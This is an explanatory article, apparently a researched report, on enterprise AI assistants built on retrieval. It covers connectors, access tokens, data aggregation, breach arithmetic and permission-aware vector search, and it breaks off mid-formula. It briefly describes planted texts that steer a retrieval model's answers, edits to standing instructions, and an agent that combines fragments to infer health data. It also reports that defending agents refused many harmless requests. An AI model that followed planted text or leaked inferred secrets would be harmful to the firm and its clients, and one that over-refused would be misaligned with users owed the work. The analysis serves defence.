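# Internal AI assistants and the damage a data breach can do: retrieval, permissions and client separation

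## How does an internal AI assistant get hold of a company's documents?

An internal AI assistant is a program that answers employees' questions from their own organisation's documents, mail and records. Search software finds the relevant material, and a large language model uses it to write the answer. Companies have traditionally kept their documents and data in separate systems (a file store, a mail server, a customer database, a personnel system), each with its own login and access rules. An assistant is useful because it works across those systems, but this also means that an intruder who breaks into it may reach everything it can read, not just the contents of one system. Security specialists use the term "blast radius" for the amount of data and the number of systems that one compromise can reach. A related worry is oversight, meaning whether the organisation can still tell who has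 seen what.

Internal AI assistants are now ordinary office software. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which draws on the files, mail and chats that a company keeps in Microsoft's cloud, has the best public figures. Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million paid Copilot seats on its July earnings call, twice the 15 million that *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) recorded in January. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) put the number of paid Microsoft 365 seats at 470 million in October, so roughly one seat in sixteen had Copilot, and probably more, since the Copilot count dates from July. Microsoft gave no new Copilot seat count in October, but it reported that daily users had grown more than fivefold in a year (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

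A seat is a licence, so the number of seats is a poor measure of use. Some of the largest buyers hold a great deal of other people's confidential information. Microsoft named NHS England, which is rolling Copilot out to 505,000 clinicians and staff, and the bank HSBC, which has 200,000 seats. It also named the accountancy firms EY, which has 400,000 employees on a software suite that includes Copilot, and KPMG, which is extending Copilot across a workforce of more than 276,000. Other firms built their own assistants. The consultancy McKinsey opened one named Lilli to its whole staff in July 2023, and about a year later McKinsey reported that 72 percent of the firm was active on it, sending more than 500,000 prompts a month.

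An imaginary firm of the same kind, but smaller, can serve as an example. It advises many clients, some of whom compete with each other, and keeps its 1.2 million documents in 12 separate stores of 100,000 each. Ana, a lawyer in its property team, wants to know how much notice a client, Tarn Foods, must give to end a warehouse lease. The answer is in one clause of the lease, but Ana does not remember which store holds the lease.

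### One question, step by step

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages: the outside sources, indexing (which happens before anyone asks a question), retrieval, assembling the text the model will receive, generating the answer, and delivering it.

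An assistant reads another system through a link called a connector. The connector for the store with the lease logs in and fetches the text of each document. Software then splits each document into chunks, which are passages it stores and searches individually. A long lease might yield 60 chunks, while a short memo might yield two. Splitting matters because a lease covers rent, repairs, insurance and much else, and Ana needs only the paragraph on notice.

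Next, a second, smaller model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The chunks and their embeddings go into the index, a store that the assistant searches from then on. If the firm's documents average ten chunks each, its index holds 12 million chunks and 12 million embeddings.

When Ana types the question, the same small model turns it into an embedding too, and the search software looks for the chunks whose numbers lie closest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space:

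$$\text{similarity}(q, c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the question's embedding and $c$ is the chunk's. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a simplified example with three, the question is (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), the lease's notice clause is (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) and a page from the canteen's menu is (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). The notice clause scores 0.99 and the menu 0.27. The clause can score well even if it never uses Ana's words, because the comparison is based on meaning. In Microsoft's example, a user searches for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor, and Copilot widens the search to words such as "elated" and "amazed". Copilot's index also supports ordinary keyword matching, which helps with names and reference numbers.

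The software takes the best few chunks, sometimes after a second model has re-sorted them, and puts them in the prompt (the text the language model receives) with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages, ideally with a link to the lease. It doesn't need to be trained on the firm's documents, and it has the passages only for the length of that request.

The similarity score doesn't reflect who may read a chunk. The notice clause in a competitor's lease may score 0.98, so a separate check has to keep it from Ana. Products differ in where they put that check.

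Some questions require a database query instead of a document search. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, contrasts a question about a company's return policy, which a passage can answer, with "How many open orders does Acme Corp have?" No document contains that number, so the model has to write a query, other software runs it, and the model puts the result into a sentence. An assistant that handles both kinds of question therefore needs access to the firm's databases as well as its documents.

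### Copying the documents, or asking each system

Microsoft uses the term "synced connector" for a link that copies content into a central index, as in the steps above. Its *Connectors overview* lists more than 100 ready-made ones, for systems such as Google Drive, Salesforce, Workday and SAP. For each item, a synced connector copies the content, descriptive data such as title and address, and the access rules. It then checks the source periodically for changes. Microsoft automatically builds an organisation-wide index of files in SharePoint, its own document store. Administrators cannot switch this index off, but they can exclude a particular site. Each user's mailbox has a separate, personal index, which Microsoft stores in the same location as the mailbox.

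The other design leaves content where it is and queries each system when someone asks a question. Microsoft calls these links federated connectors, and Bhatia (2026), in *Federated Copilot connectors*, announced their general availability in May. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI models to other software. Ana signs in once to the system that holds the lease. When she asks a question, the assistant sends that system a search request in her name, the system returns matching text, and the text goes into the prompt. According to Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview*, Microsoft 365 keeps no copy of the source data and the source system enforces all the permissions. Bhatia says this design is useful because answers reflect the source as it is at that moment, and because a hospital or bank can let staff consult restricted records that stay in their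 original system.

Copying has advantages too. OpenAI's training material for ChatGPT administrators describes retrieval from an index built in advance as faster and more specific than a one-time request to the connected system. A single index also lets the assistant rank the contents of all 12 stores together. With live querying, Ana's question may have to go to 12 search functions of uneven quality, and the assistant has to wait for the slowest. The drawback of copying is that it puts a second set of the firm's documents in a new place, and that set is always slightly out of date.

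Suppliers have not settled on one method. Microsoft sells both advance indexing and live access. OpenAI also offered both for a time. In July 2026, its *Microsoft Teams app with admin-managed sync in ChatGPT* explained how administrators could have ChatGPT index a company's Teams messages in advance. By December OpenAI had withdrawn that option, and its *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* told administrators to review their controls on live access instead. Large firms also mix methods. In a podcast published by McKinsey, Erik Roth, the partner who leads development of its assistant Lilli, said Lilli was not a RAG system but an "orchestration layer" over many kinds of knowledge inside and outside the firm.

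### Whose rights the assistant uses

Every document in the firm's stores has an access control list (ACL), the record of which people and groups may open it. The Tarn Foods lease might list two partners by name and one group, "Property team". Ana is not on the list but belongs to the group, so the lease opens. Written out, a user $u$ may open a document $d$ if

$$(\{u\} \cup G(u)) \cap A(d) \neq \varnothing$$

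where $G(u)$ is the set of groups that $u$ belongs to and $A(d)$ is the document's ACL. Groups save labour, because adding a new colleague to "Property team" opens thousands of documents in one step. They also mean that an ACL is useless without the membership lists. An assistant that copies documents and wants to respect their ACLs must therefore copy the memberships as well, and keep both up to date.

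An assistant can reach a system in two ways. It can act with the user's own rights, which Microsoft calls delegated permission. It can then reach only what the user can already access and the company has also permitted the program to access. Or it can act through a service account, an identity that belongs to the program. An administrator grants the account's rights in advance, and they do not depend on who is asking. Microsoft calls these application permissions.

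Permissions with similar names can give very different levels of access. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* lists Files.Read.All for the live design, where it covers the files that the signed-in user can access. The Teams indexing that OpenAI later withdrew required Chat.Read.All as an application permission, which covered every chat message in the organisation, including those between people who had never opened ChatGPT. It also required ten other permissions, including the right to read all groups and all group memberships. Administrators could choose which teams and chats to index, but they did so in ChatGPT's settings, and the permissions granted in Microsoft's system still covered the whole organisation.

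Assistants that copy documents into an index tend to use service accounts, because the index has to contain whatever any employee might later be entitled to find. The connector therefore needs permission to read all of it, which no ordinary employee has. The assistant must then reproduce each person's restrictions in its own software. If that software fails, nothing else stops an employee from seeing restricted documents, whereas a source system queried under the employee's own account would block the request.

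Both arrangements rely on access tokens, which are stored credentials that let one program act in another system with the rights a user or administrator granted. When Ana connects the assistant to SharePoint, Microsoft's login service issues the assistant a token, so she never gives it her password. OpenAI also requests a permission named offline_access, which keeps the connection working without a new sign-in for every request. This is convenient, but it leaves working credentials in the assistant's storage even when nobody is using it. If 500 employees each connect four systems, the assistant holds credentials for 2,000 connections, which together give access to everything any of those employees can open in those systems. A service account provides the same access, or more, with one credential.

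### What builds up inside the assistant

After some months of use, the assistant has built up its own store of data. Tokens, conversations and instructions accumulate whatever the design, but live querying avoids also storing copies of the documents' text and permissions.

- Chunks and embeddings, which under the copying design amount to a searchable duplicate of the 12 stores.
- Copied permissions, meaning the ACLs and group memberships. They tell a reader who works for which client even without a single document. They also lag behind the originals. In the Teams indexing, OpenAI warned that permission changes took effect only after the next refresh, so somebody removed from a chat could have kept access to its indexed messages for a while.
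- Access tokens for every connected system.
- Chat histories. These contain the questions, the answers and whatever the answers quoted from the firm's documents. The question can be the sensitive part: a partner who asks what the firm stands to lose if Tarn Foods becomes insolvent has put a secret into the log before any answer arrives. Logs can outlast a user's wish to hide them. ChatGPT lets employees lock a conversation behind a PIN, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026) make clear that locked chats stay in the message logs available for compliance purposes. The volumes are large, too. Microsoft put the number of Copilot interactions that its compliance product had audited by July at more than 50 billion.
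- Memories, where the product has them. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the memory feature may retain relevant information from a connected app unless the app or source restricts this. Text that the live design never indexed can thus still leave a trace in the assistant.
- Standing instructions that govern the assistant's behaviour. The main one is usually a system prompt, text that the operator writes and the model receives ahead of every conversation: which sources to prefer, what to refuse, how to cite. Products add others, such as the "skills" in ChatGPT, which OpenAI describes as instructions for a task. They take up almost no space next to 1.2 million documents, but anyone who can edit them can change the answers that every employee gets.

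## What changes when separate stores can be searched from one place?

Security researchers studied the effects of pooling data long before AI assistants existed. Working mostly on military databases, they used the term "aggregation problem" for cases where a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. *NCSC Technical Report 005*, a 1996 survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, takes its definition from a 1989 paper by Teresa Lunt of the research institute SRI International. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. An outsider would learn almost nothing from a single number, but might learn from the whole book how many people work in each unit.

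In the telephone book, the sensitivity comes from quantity, but it can also come from a link between items of different kinds. A workshop paper by Sushil Jajodia, collected in *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (Burns, 1993), gives the example of two unclassified lists, one of employees' names and one of salaries, which become classified when someone matches each name to its salary.

The example firm could run into both kinds. One invoice to Tarn Foods reveals little, but the full set of invoices would show a competitor what every client pays. In another case, the travel store might record that two Tarn directors flew to Oslo, the calendar might show them meeting the firm's takeover specialists, and the billing system might list a new project with a code name. Anyone who sees all three records can guess that Tarn is about to buy a company or sell itself.

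*Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets US officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That association must itself meet the standards for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it. Officials therefore can't classify a collection for its size alone and must be able to say what it reveals.

It is often difficult to decide when records need more protection together than they do separately. A speaker at Burns's workshop said that in some army systems, more than five records together were secret but five or fewer were not. Some participants objected that the secret was what a reader could infer from the records, not the set of records. According to Ashby and colleagues, some researchers consider such rules fundamentally unsound. Agencies kept them for practical reasons. Engineers could not run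 a network if every report of a failed circuit were secret, yet a list of all current failures would show an attacker where the network was weakest. Motro, Marks and Jajodia argued in *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (1994) that it should be possible to name the specific secrets in a database and protect each against over-disclosure.

One remedy in the survey, attributed to Lunt, is to split the data. If 1,000 items become sensitive once somebody holds more than 300, the owner can divide them into ten blocks of 100 and let each user open at most three. The drawback is that some people will need an item in a block they cannot open. A firm with 12 stores and 12 logins limits aggregation in a similar way by accident, because few people have access to all 12 and fewer still have the patience to search them. Once one search covers all the stores, people with access no longer need that patience,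 and probably nobody at the firm decided to remove this limit.

### What a language model adds

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, restates the problem for AI. A person may open each of the documents $d_1, \dots, d_j$, and a model combines them into a result:

$$f(d_1, d_2, \dots, d_j) \to r$$

Tallam says that whether the person is also entitled to $r$ is unsolved in the general case, and gives reasons why AI makes the problem harder. Nobody has formally specified how $f$, a neural network, behaves. The software may pick its documents as it goes, so nobody can approve the combination beforehand, and the person asking may never learn which documents contributed. Database managers had older remedies, such as auditing queries or adding random noise to statistics, but Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using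 AI Agents*, point out that neither of these carries over directly to software that reads many kinds of text and reasons in ordinary language.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured how well models combine fragments. They gave several AI agents one table each, none of them sensitive alone. One table might match customer numbers to names, another might match them to purchases, and a third might match purchases to the health conditions in insurance claims. An attacking agent then questioned the others in turn. In one illustration, it could work out that John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and was probably worried about his heart.

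The attacker succeeded in more than 60 percent of the sensitive cases when the defending agents only reasoned step by step before answering. This is close to a worst case, because Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask. When the defenders also tried to guess what the questioner was after, they blocked 89 to 97 percent of sensitive questions, but success on harmless requests fell to between 53 and 62 percent. In this experiment, separate agents held the tables and each could refuse a question, a safeguard that is missing when a single assistant may read all three tables.

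### The arithmetic of a breach

Suppose that each of the firm's 12 stores has a 2 percent chance per year of a break-in, that break-ins are independent, and that an intruder who gets into a store takes all 100,000 of its documents. The 2 percent is invented to make the sums easy. The firm then loses an average of 12 × 0.02 × 100,000 = 24,000 documents a year. The chance of losing all 1.2 million in the same year is 0.02¹², or about 4 in a thousand billion billion.

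Now the firm adds an assistant with a full central copy, which has its own 2 percent chance of a break-in. Each document now sits in two places, and it stays safe only if both hold. With $N$ documents, a yearly chance $p$ for each store and $c$ for the copy, the expected loss is

$$N\,[1 - (1-p)(1-c)] = 1{,}200{,}000 \times (1 - 0.98^2) = 47{,}520$$

The average annual loss has nearly doubled, and the chance of losing everything has risen from almost zero to 2 percent. If the copy replaced the stores, the average would return to 24,000, with no loss in 49 years out of 50 and a total loss in the other.

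| Arrangement | Average documents lost per year | Chance of losing some | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate stores | 24,000 | 21.5% | practically zero |
| 12 stores and a full copy | 47,520 | 23.1% | 2% |
| The copy alone | 24,000 | 2% | 2% |

The most doubtful assumption is that breaches of the separate stores are independent, which makes the old arrangement look safer than it was. Most firms run their stores behind one login system with the same few administrators, so one stolen administrator's password may open them all. If the chance of that is 1 percent per year, the firm already had a 1 percent chance of total loss before it bought the assistant. The copy raises this to about 3 percent, a much smaller proportional increase than the independence assumption implies.

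The equal 2 percent is a guess too. A central copy is a more attractive target than any one store, but the firm may guard it better.

Intruders do not always take everything. If they typically take 50,000 documents before someone notices, an average of 12,000 documents a year would be stolen from 12 separate stores, compared with 1,000 from a single store. Pooling therefore reduces the average number of documents stolen, but it lets the thief choose the 50,000 from all 1.2 million.

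The sums also treat harm as proportional to the number of documents, which is doubtful because of the aggregation problem. A rough way to allow for this is to count the pairs of documents a thief could compare. One store has about 5 billion pairs, and the pooled collection has 720 billion, or 144 times as many. Most pairs reveal nothing, so this probably overstates the effect. By this measure, the expected yearly loss from a single pooled store is about ten times that from 12 separate ones, even though both lose 24,000 documents in an average year.

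### Four things that pile up in one place

*E-MIA* (2026), a study of attacks on RAG systems, describes RAG as shifting key assets from the model to the document collection and its index. A firm can also pool content by training a model further on its documents, but it can then no longer check permissions document by document. *Position* (2025), by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, all at Microsoft, warns that training on several departments' data without access control "flattens internal data silos". It proposes giving such a model only to people who may open every document in its training set. Stolen content is the hardest loss to undo, because a firm cannot cancel a document as it can a password.

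An assistant that queries all 12 stores live doesn't gather their documents in one place, but it does gather their access tokens. An intruder who takes those tokens can fetch much the same documents as a central copy would hold, so the calculation for a central copy still roughly applies, although the firm can limit the loss by cancelling the tokens quickly. The tokens also give access to things a copy would lack, such as this morning's mail, and some allow the holder to change files or send messages.

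The log of what staff ask the assistant contains some information that isn't in any of the 12 stores, such as the partner's question about Tarn Foods' possible insolvency. A thief who reads the log can learn what the firm's partners are worrying about that week, even if they haven't written it in a file. At the rate McKinsey reported for Lilli, the log would grow by more than 6 million prompts a year.

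An intruder can do harm without taking any data, by changing the answers the assistant gives. Before the assistant, someone who altered a document in one store misled only the people who opened it. *Privacy-Preserving RAG by Concealing Sensitive Information from External LLMs* (2026) describes attacks in which a few malicious texts in the document collection lead the model to give the attacker's chosen answer to a question the attacker has also chosen. Everyone at the firm who asks that question could then get the false answer. An intruder who could edit the assistant's standing instructions would be able to influence even more answers.

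### What a stolen account can open, and how fast

Suppose a thief steals Ana's password. Her account can open 80,000 of the firm's 1.2 million documents. If the firm's AI assistant checks permissions correctly, adding it doesn't change that number, but the thief can find the documents that matter faster.

By hand, a thief who checks 60 documents an hour and goes unnoticed for 40 working hours gets through 2,400, or 3 percent of what the account can open. In general, a thief sees at most

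$$\min(R,\; v \times T)$$

documents, where $R$ is the number the account can open, $v$ is how many the thief can check per hour and $T$ is the time before somebody notices. The assistant leaves $R$ alone and raises $v$ enormously, since each question searches passages from all 80,000 documents at once. The thief can ask which clients are planning to sell a business and read the answer in a few seconds. If the firm would have taken a year to notice the theft, a patient thief might have found most of the same things anyway, so the assistant makes the most difference at firms that detect intruders quickly.

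Searching separate stores from one place also makes it easier for curious employees to find material they were not meant to see. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to view, but that many can view far more than anyone intended. Much of that material used to stay private because finding it took hours. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems relied on friction to deter the overly curious, and that "agents don't get frustrated or tired". His point is hard to dispute, though he has a commercial interest in it because Zenity sells software for monitoring agents.

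An assistant can also let a stolen account open more than it could otherwise, if the assistant's permission check fails or the account belongs to an administrator of the assistant.

### Pooling is older than AI

Companies have pooled data for decades on shared drives, in data warehouses (central databases that gather records from many systems for analysis) and through ordinary workplace search engines. Ashby and colleagues remark that every database is in some sense an aggregation, and that much of its value comes from gathering information together. Leaks from pooled data are also an old problem. Wang, Wijesekera and Jajodia (2002) noted in *Cardinality-Based Inference Control in Sum-Only Data Cubes* that analysts could still infer sensitive individual values from warehouses that showed them only fixed totals.

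If the example firm already had a search engine with a full copy of its documents, its expected loss was 47,520 a year before it bought an assistant. An assistant that uses the same search engine adds no new copy. *AgenticRAG* (2026) describes such a system, which works with a company's existing search and preserves its document access controls. An assistant that builds its own index makes a third copy, which raises the expected loss to about 70,600 a year if each copy has a 2 percent chance of being breached in a year.

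Older search engines shared some of the assistant's other concentrations of access and data, such as an account with broad rights to read files and a log of searches. But a search log holds a few words per query, while a prompt to an assistant may contain several pasted paragraphs. Staff also had to open the documents a search engine listed, so a planted file had to get past a human reader. With an assistant, they may read only the answer.

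A single well-defended store can be safer than 12 neglected ones. Suppose nobody patches the old stores and each has a 5 percent yearly chance of a break-in. On average they lose 60,000 documents a year, and the chance of at least one break-in in a year is 46 percent. One new store with a full-time security team and a 1 percent chance of a break-in loses 12,000 on average. If we count documents, replacing the 12 stores reduces the average loss whenever the new store's risk is below 5 percent. If we count pairs of documents, which allows for aggregation, the new store's risk has to be below about 0.65 percent, so the store with the security team would be worse than the 12 old ones. Counting documents is probably closer to the truth for a firm with unrelated leases, and counting pairs for one that handles the affairs of competing clients.

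In either case the firm has to close the old stores, but with most assistants they stay in use. Adding a copy while keeping the originals lowers the expected loss only if it makes the originals safer, for instance because the firm removes most employees' direct logins to them. If the breach risk is 2 percent for each store and 0.5 percent for the copy, each store's risk would have to fall below about 1.5 percent for the expected loss to drop. If the copy is as easy to break into as each store was, no improvement to the stores is enough.

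## How does a retrieval system enforce each document's permissions?

Similarity scores don't reflect permissions, so the passages closest to Ana's question may include some from leases she isn't allowed to read. Permission-aware retrieval gives the model only passages that the person asking is allowed to open. The permission check can run before the search, after it, or in the source system when the question is asked. It must always run before the model reads any passages, because no simple rule can separate out a forbidden passage once the model has blended it into an answer.

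### Checking before the search or after it

Both of these methods use the permissions that the connector copied along with the documents. The software starts by listing every identity that counts as Ana, meaning her own account and all the groups she belongs to. Filtering first then narrows the index to the chunks she may read, and searches only those:

```
if the user is unknown: return nothing
identities = the user + every group the user belongs to
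readable   = all chunks whose document's ACL names one of identities
results    = the 10 chunks in readable closest to the question
give results and the question to the model
```

Filtering afterwards searches the whole index and throws away what the user may not read. If too few chunks survive, it searches again with a longer list:

```
if the user is unknown: return nothing
identities = the user + every group the user belongs to
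n = 10
repeat:
    candidates = the n chunks in the whole index closest to the question
    results    = candidates whose document's ACL names one of identities
    stop if results has 10 or more, or if n covers the whole index
    n = 2 × n
give the first 10 results and the question to the model
```

If the search itself were perfect, both would give the model the same ten chunks. They differ in cost. Take Ben, a trainee who may open 24,000 of the firm's 1.2 million documents, or 2 percent. Suppose that whether Ben may read a chunk has nothing to do with how relevant it is. The ten closest chunks then contain 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 readable ones on average, and in 82 percent of searches (0.98¹⁰) they contain none. To expect $k$ readable results for someone who can read a share $s$ of the index, the software needs

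$$n = \frac{k}{s} = \frac{10}{0.02} = 500$$

candidates. Even 500 will fall short of ten nearly half the time, because ten is only the average. A 95 percent chance of finding ten takes about 780. In the loop above, Ben's question would typically need six or seven searches. Ana, who can open 80,000 documents, needs only about 150 candidates for the same expected ten.

In practice the list has to be longer still. Search software usually finds the closest chunks approximately, and to do so reliably it keeps a working list several times longer than the number of results it returns. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, put the usual multiple at 5 to 10 and argue that the list must also grow in inverse proportion to the share of the index that the user may read. For Ben that makes it 50 times longer, or 2,500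 to 5,000 entries. Software such as pgvector, which adds this kind of search to the PostgreSQL database, typically caps the list at 1,000, so Ben could miss documents he is allowed to see.

Visibility and relevance are often related, usually in a way that helps the user. Ana mostly asks about property, and her team can read most of the property files. If she can read 60 percent of the chunks near her question, 17 candidates are enough. Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, propose a measure of this effect, which compares the share of items that pass the filter near the question with the share in the whole collection. The relationship can also work against the user. If Ben asks about the firm's pay plans, the closest several thousand chunks may all belong to the personnel department, and the software has to search through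 them before it reaches anything he may read. By then the results will be useless, so the program should stop early and report that it found nothing.

### Why filtering first is hard

Filtering by permission before searching means the software never touches a forbidden chunk, but the shortcuts that make search fast complicate this approach. An exact search compares the question with every embedding. With 12 million chunks and 768 numbers in each embedding, that takes about 9.2 billion multiplications per question. Approximate nearest-neighbour search finds nearly all of the closest chunks with a small fraction of that work.

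The most common shortcut is a graph called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). When the software builds the index, it links each chunk to perhaps 16 others with similar meanings. A search enters the graph at some chunk, moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the question, and repeats this until no neighbour is closer than the current chunk. Upper layers with fewer chunks and longer links let the search cross the index in a few jumps.

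Those links don't reflect permissions. If the search can move only through chunks that Ben can read, each chunk has on average 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 usable neighbours, and 72 percent of chunks have none. The search gets stuck near where it started. *Curator* (Jin, Maggs and colleagues, 2026) calls this connectivity breakdown and explains why adding links is a poor solution. To leave Ben 16 usable neighbours, the index would need 16 / 0.02 = 800 links per chunk. At four bytes a link, the links for 12 million chunks would take up 38 gigabytes, slightly more than the embeddings.

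The system can skip the graph and compare the question with every chunk the user may read. Ben's 24,000 documents come to about 240,000 chunks, a fiftieth of the index, which an ordinary server can manage. For a senior partner who can read half the index, each question would take 4.6 billion multiplications. Alternatively, the system can test permissions during a graph search, passing through forbidden chunks but never adding them to the results. According to *E2E* (2026), most systems filter afterwards because filtering first may disconnect the graph, so they score many chunks that they then discard. The smaller the share of the index a user can read, the more of this work is wasted. A benchmark, *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), found that methods that filter afterwards slow down more than specialised indexes when few items match.

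Existing products handle this unevenly. Amanbayev and colleagues tested three widely used ones, FAISS, Milvus and pgvector, on a collection of films and reviews. They measured recall, the share of the truly closest matching items that a search returns. Milvus had the steadiest recall because it switches to an exact search when few items match. The query planner in pgvector often picked the approximate index even where an exact scan would have found everything in about the same time. An index that sorts items into clusters also beat the graph index when few items matched. The filters were facts about films, but this kind of software handles a permission like any other filter, so the results should carry over.

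Poor recall can cause wrong answers, but it doesn't leak documents. A search with a recall of 0.95 misses one in twenty of the chunks it should have found. The permission test on each chunk is still exact, so the search doesn't show anyone a forbidden chunk. However, Ben may read that the lease has no notice clause because the search missed it.

Some databases can't apply a separate access rule to each item in a vector search. DynamoDB, a database from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers fine-grained access rules for ordinary queries, but its documentation warns that they have no effect on vector search. Administrators can control access only to an index as a whole. In June 2026 Yalamarthi and Pappachan wrote that modern vector databases in general do not fully support fine-grained access control. A firm that assumes its old database's rules also apply to its new index could expose everything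 in that index.

### Splitting the index by role

If searching one shared index is slow, the firm could build a separate index for each role, such as "property lawyer" or "personnel officer". Each index would contain only the chunks that role may read, so the system would have no unreadable chunks to discard. This would take more memory, because a memo open to 50 roles would appear in 50 indexes.

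*HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise between a single index and many separate ones. The system starts with one index and repeatedly splits off groups of roles whose documents overlap, copying shared documents where the gain in speed justifies it, until it reaches a memory limit. Each part can still contain chunks that some of its users aren't allowed to read, so the system filters the results after the search. It discards far fewer results than it would with a single index, because each part contains mostly material its users can read.

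They tested it on a million rows of Wikipedia text, with 1,000 invented users and 100 roles, and tuned every method to a recall of 0.95. The baseline was PostgreSQL's row-level security, which in these tests filtered a single shared index afterwards. The results for ten-item searches depended heavily on how they assigned the permissions:

| How roles received documents | Share of the index a user can read | Memory for one index per role | HoneyBee against the baseline |
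|---|---|---|---|
| Company hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5× | 6× faster with 1.4× memory |
| At random | 5.4% | 3.8× | 1.3× faster with 1.9× memory |
| Layered job functions, up to 3 roles per user | 12.8% | 7× | over 2× faster with about 3× memory |
| Layered job functions, up to 9 roles per user | 28.5% | 7× | little to gain, as the baseline is already fast |

With 100 results instead of ten, the best case was 13.5 times faster for 1.24 times the memory. Splitting helps when permissions follow the organisation's structure, because each part then serves a coherent group. When permissions are random, every part contains a bit of everything. Years of ad hoc sharing could make a real firm's permissions more random, and the firm would then gain less than the headline figures.

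An even finer split, with one index for each combination of roles that somebody holds, took between 75 and 408 times the baseline's memory when users could have several roles, and searches were only slightly faster. For the example firm, whose embeddings alone take up 37 gigabytes, 75 times would be about 2.8 terabytes.

Han and colleagues' system, VEDA, sorts chunks into blocks according to the exact set of roles that may read them. It then copies some blocks and merges others until it reaches a storage limit. For each query, it first searches the blocks that the user may read in full, then searches mixed blocks only if they might contain a closer match. In three collections of between 212,000 and 2 million items, with 64 to 87 roles, one index per role would have needed 5.3 to 15.1 times the storage. Han and colleagues report that VEDA was 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee across several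 storage limits, some only slightly above the size of the data. They ran these comparisons themselves on a single Apple computer, so the exact ratios may not hold on a company's servers.

Jin and colleagues' system, Curator, avoids copying the embeddings by adding a second index that sorts all the chunks into one tree of clusters, in which each label, such as a role, has its own compact set of pointers. Searches still use the ordinary graph when the user can read most of the collection, but switch to the tree when the user can read little of it. In those cases Curator was up to 20.9 times faster than an exact scan of the readable items, and it added only 4.3 percent to memory. A newer design, *Dynamic Graph Indexing for Label-Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026), matched Curator on two collections and outperformed it about a hundredfold on a third when the filters combined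 several conditions.

These systems reduce the computing resources needed for strict filtering, which removes one excuse for skipping it. They all depend on a correct list of who may read what.

### Asking the source system

The source system always has the current permissions, so an assistant that queries each system live has no copy of them to go out of date.

An assistant with a central index can also check permissions with the source. Checking all 500 of Ben's candidates one at a time, at 50 milliseconds each, would take 25 seconds. The software can save time by using the copied permissions to find 20 likely chunks and checking only those with the source, which takes one second, or less if the requests run in parallel. If the source denies access or doesn't respond, the software drops the chunk. This catches anyone whose access has ended since the last copy, but it doesn't help someone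 who has gained access since then, because the copied permissions have already filtered out the document.

For questions that need a database query, the software has to check permissions when someone asks the question. There may be no document with an ACL to copy, and the permission required depends on which customer and records the question involves. Ahmed recommends making these checks outside the language model and before any query runs, so that nothing the model writes can give a person access to more data. In a small test, two programs answered the same 21 questions for four kinds of user. One turned each question straight into a query and broke the access rules seven times. The other checked the rules first and never broke them, and the two were right equally often on the questions both answered. Ahmed gave both programs a correct reading of each question, so the test doesn't cover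 cases where software misunderstands whose records someone wants.

A question may draw on several systems when the user has permission to see only some of them. If Ana may see a client's bills but not its complaints and asks about both, the software can refuse, answer only the part about bills and explain why, or ask her to narrow the question. Answering only the part about bills without telling her is the riskiest choice, because she may think the answer is complete.

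### How copied permissions go out of date

To copy an ACL accurately, the software has to follow groups that belong to other groups. Ana is in "Property team", which may belong to "All lawyers", which belongs to "London office". She should therefore be able to see a document open to "London office", even though that group doesn't list her directly. If the software checks only her immediate group, she loses access to documents she should see, and will probably complain. But nobody complains if a removed subgroup mistakenly keeps its access.

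Deny rules are more dangerous to miss. Some systems let an owner open a document to a group and exclude one member of it, perhaps because Ana's brother is a director of Tarn Foods. If $P(u)$ is the set of identities that count as the user and $X(d)$ is the list of those the owner has excluded, the rule becomes

$$P(u) \cap A(d) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P(u) \cap X(d) = \varnothing$$

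A connector that copies only $A(d)$ gives Ana exactly the document that somebody took the trouble to keep from her.

Shared links are hard to represent in an ACL, which lists people and groups, because a link that anyone at the firm can use gives access to whoever has the address. When an owner sends such a link to three people, the connector can add the whole firm to the ACL, but then the document appears in everyone's searches. If it ignores the link instead, the three recipients can't find the document through the assistant.

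A retrieval system can keep using old permissions after they change. Suppose the connector rereads permissions every four hours and takes 30 minutes to process them, and the search software caches group memberships for up to 15 minutes to save time. The connector reads the lists at 09:00. At 09:05 Ana moves to the tax team, and an administrator removes her from "Property team". She immediately loses access to the property files in the file store. But the connector doesn't read the lists again until 13:00, it finishes processing them at 13:30, and the last cached copy expires at 13:45. The assistant can therefore keep quoting property files to her for 4 hours and 40 minutes, long enough for her to ask 560 questions at one every 30 seconds.

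For an interval $T$ between readings, a processing time $L$ and a cache lifetime $C$, the longest window and the average one are

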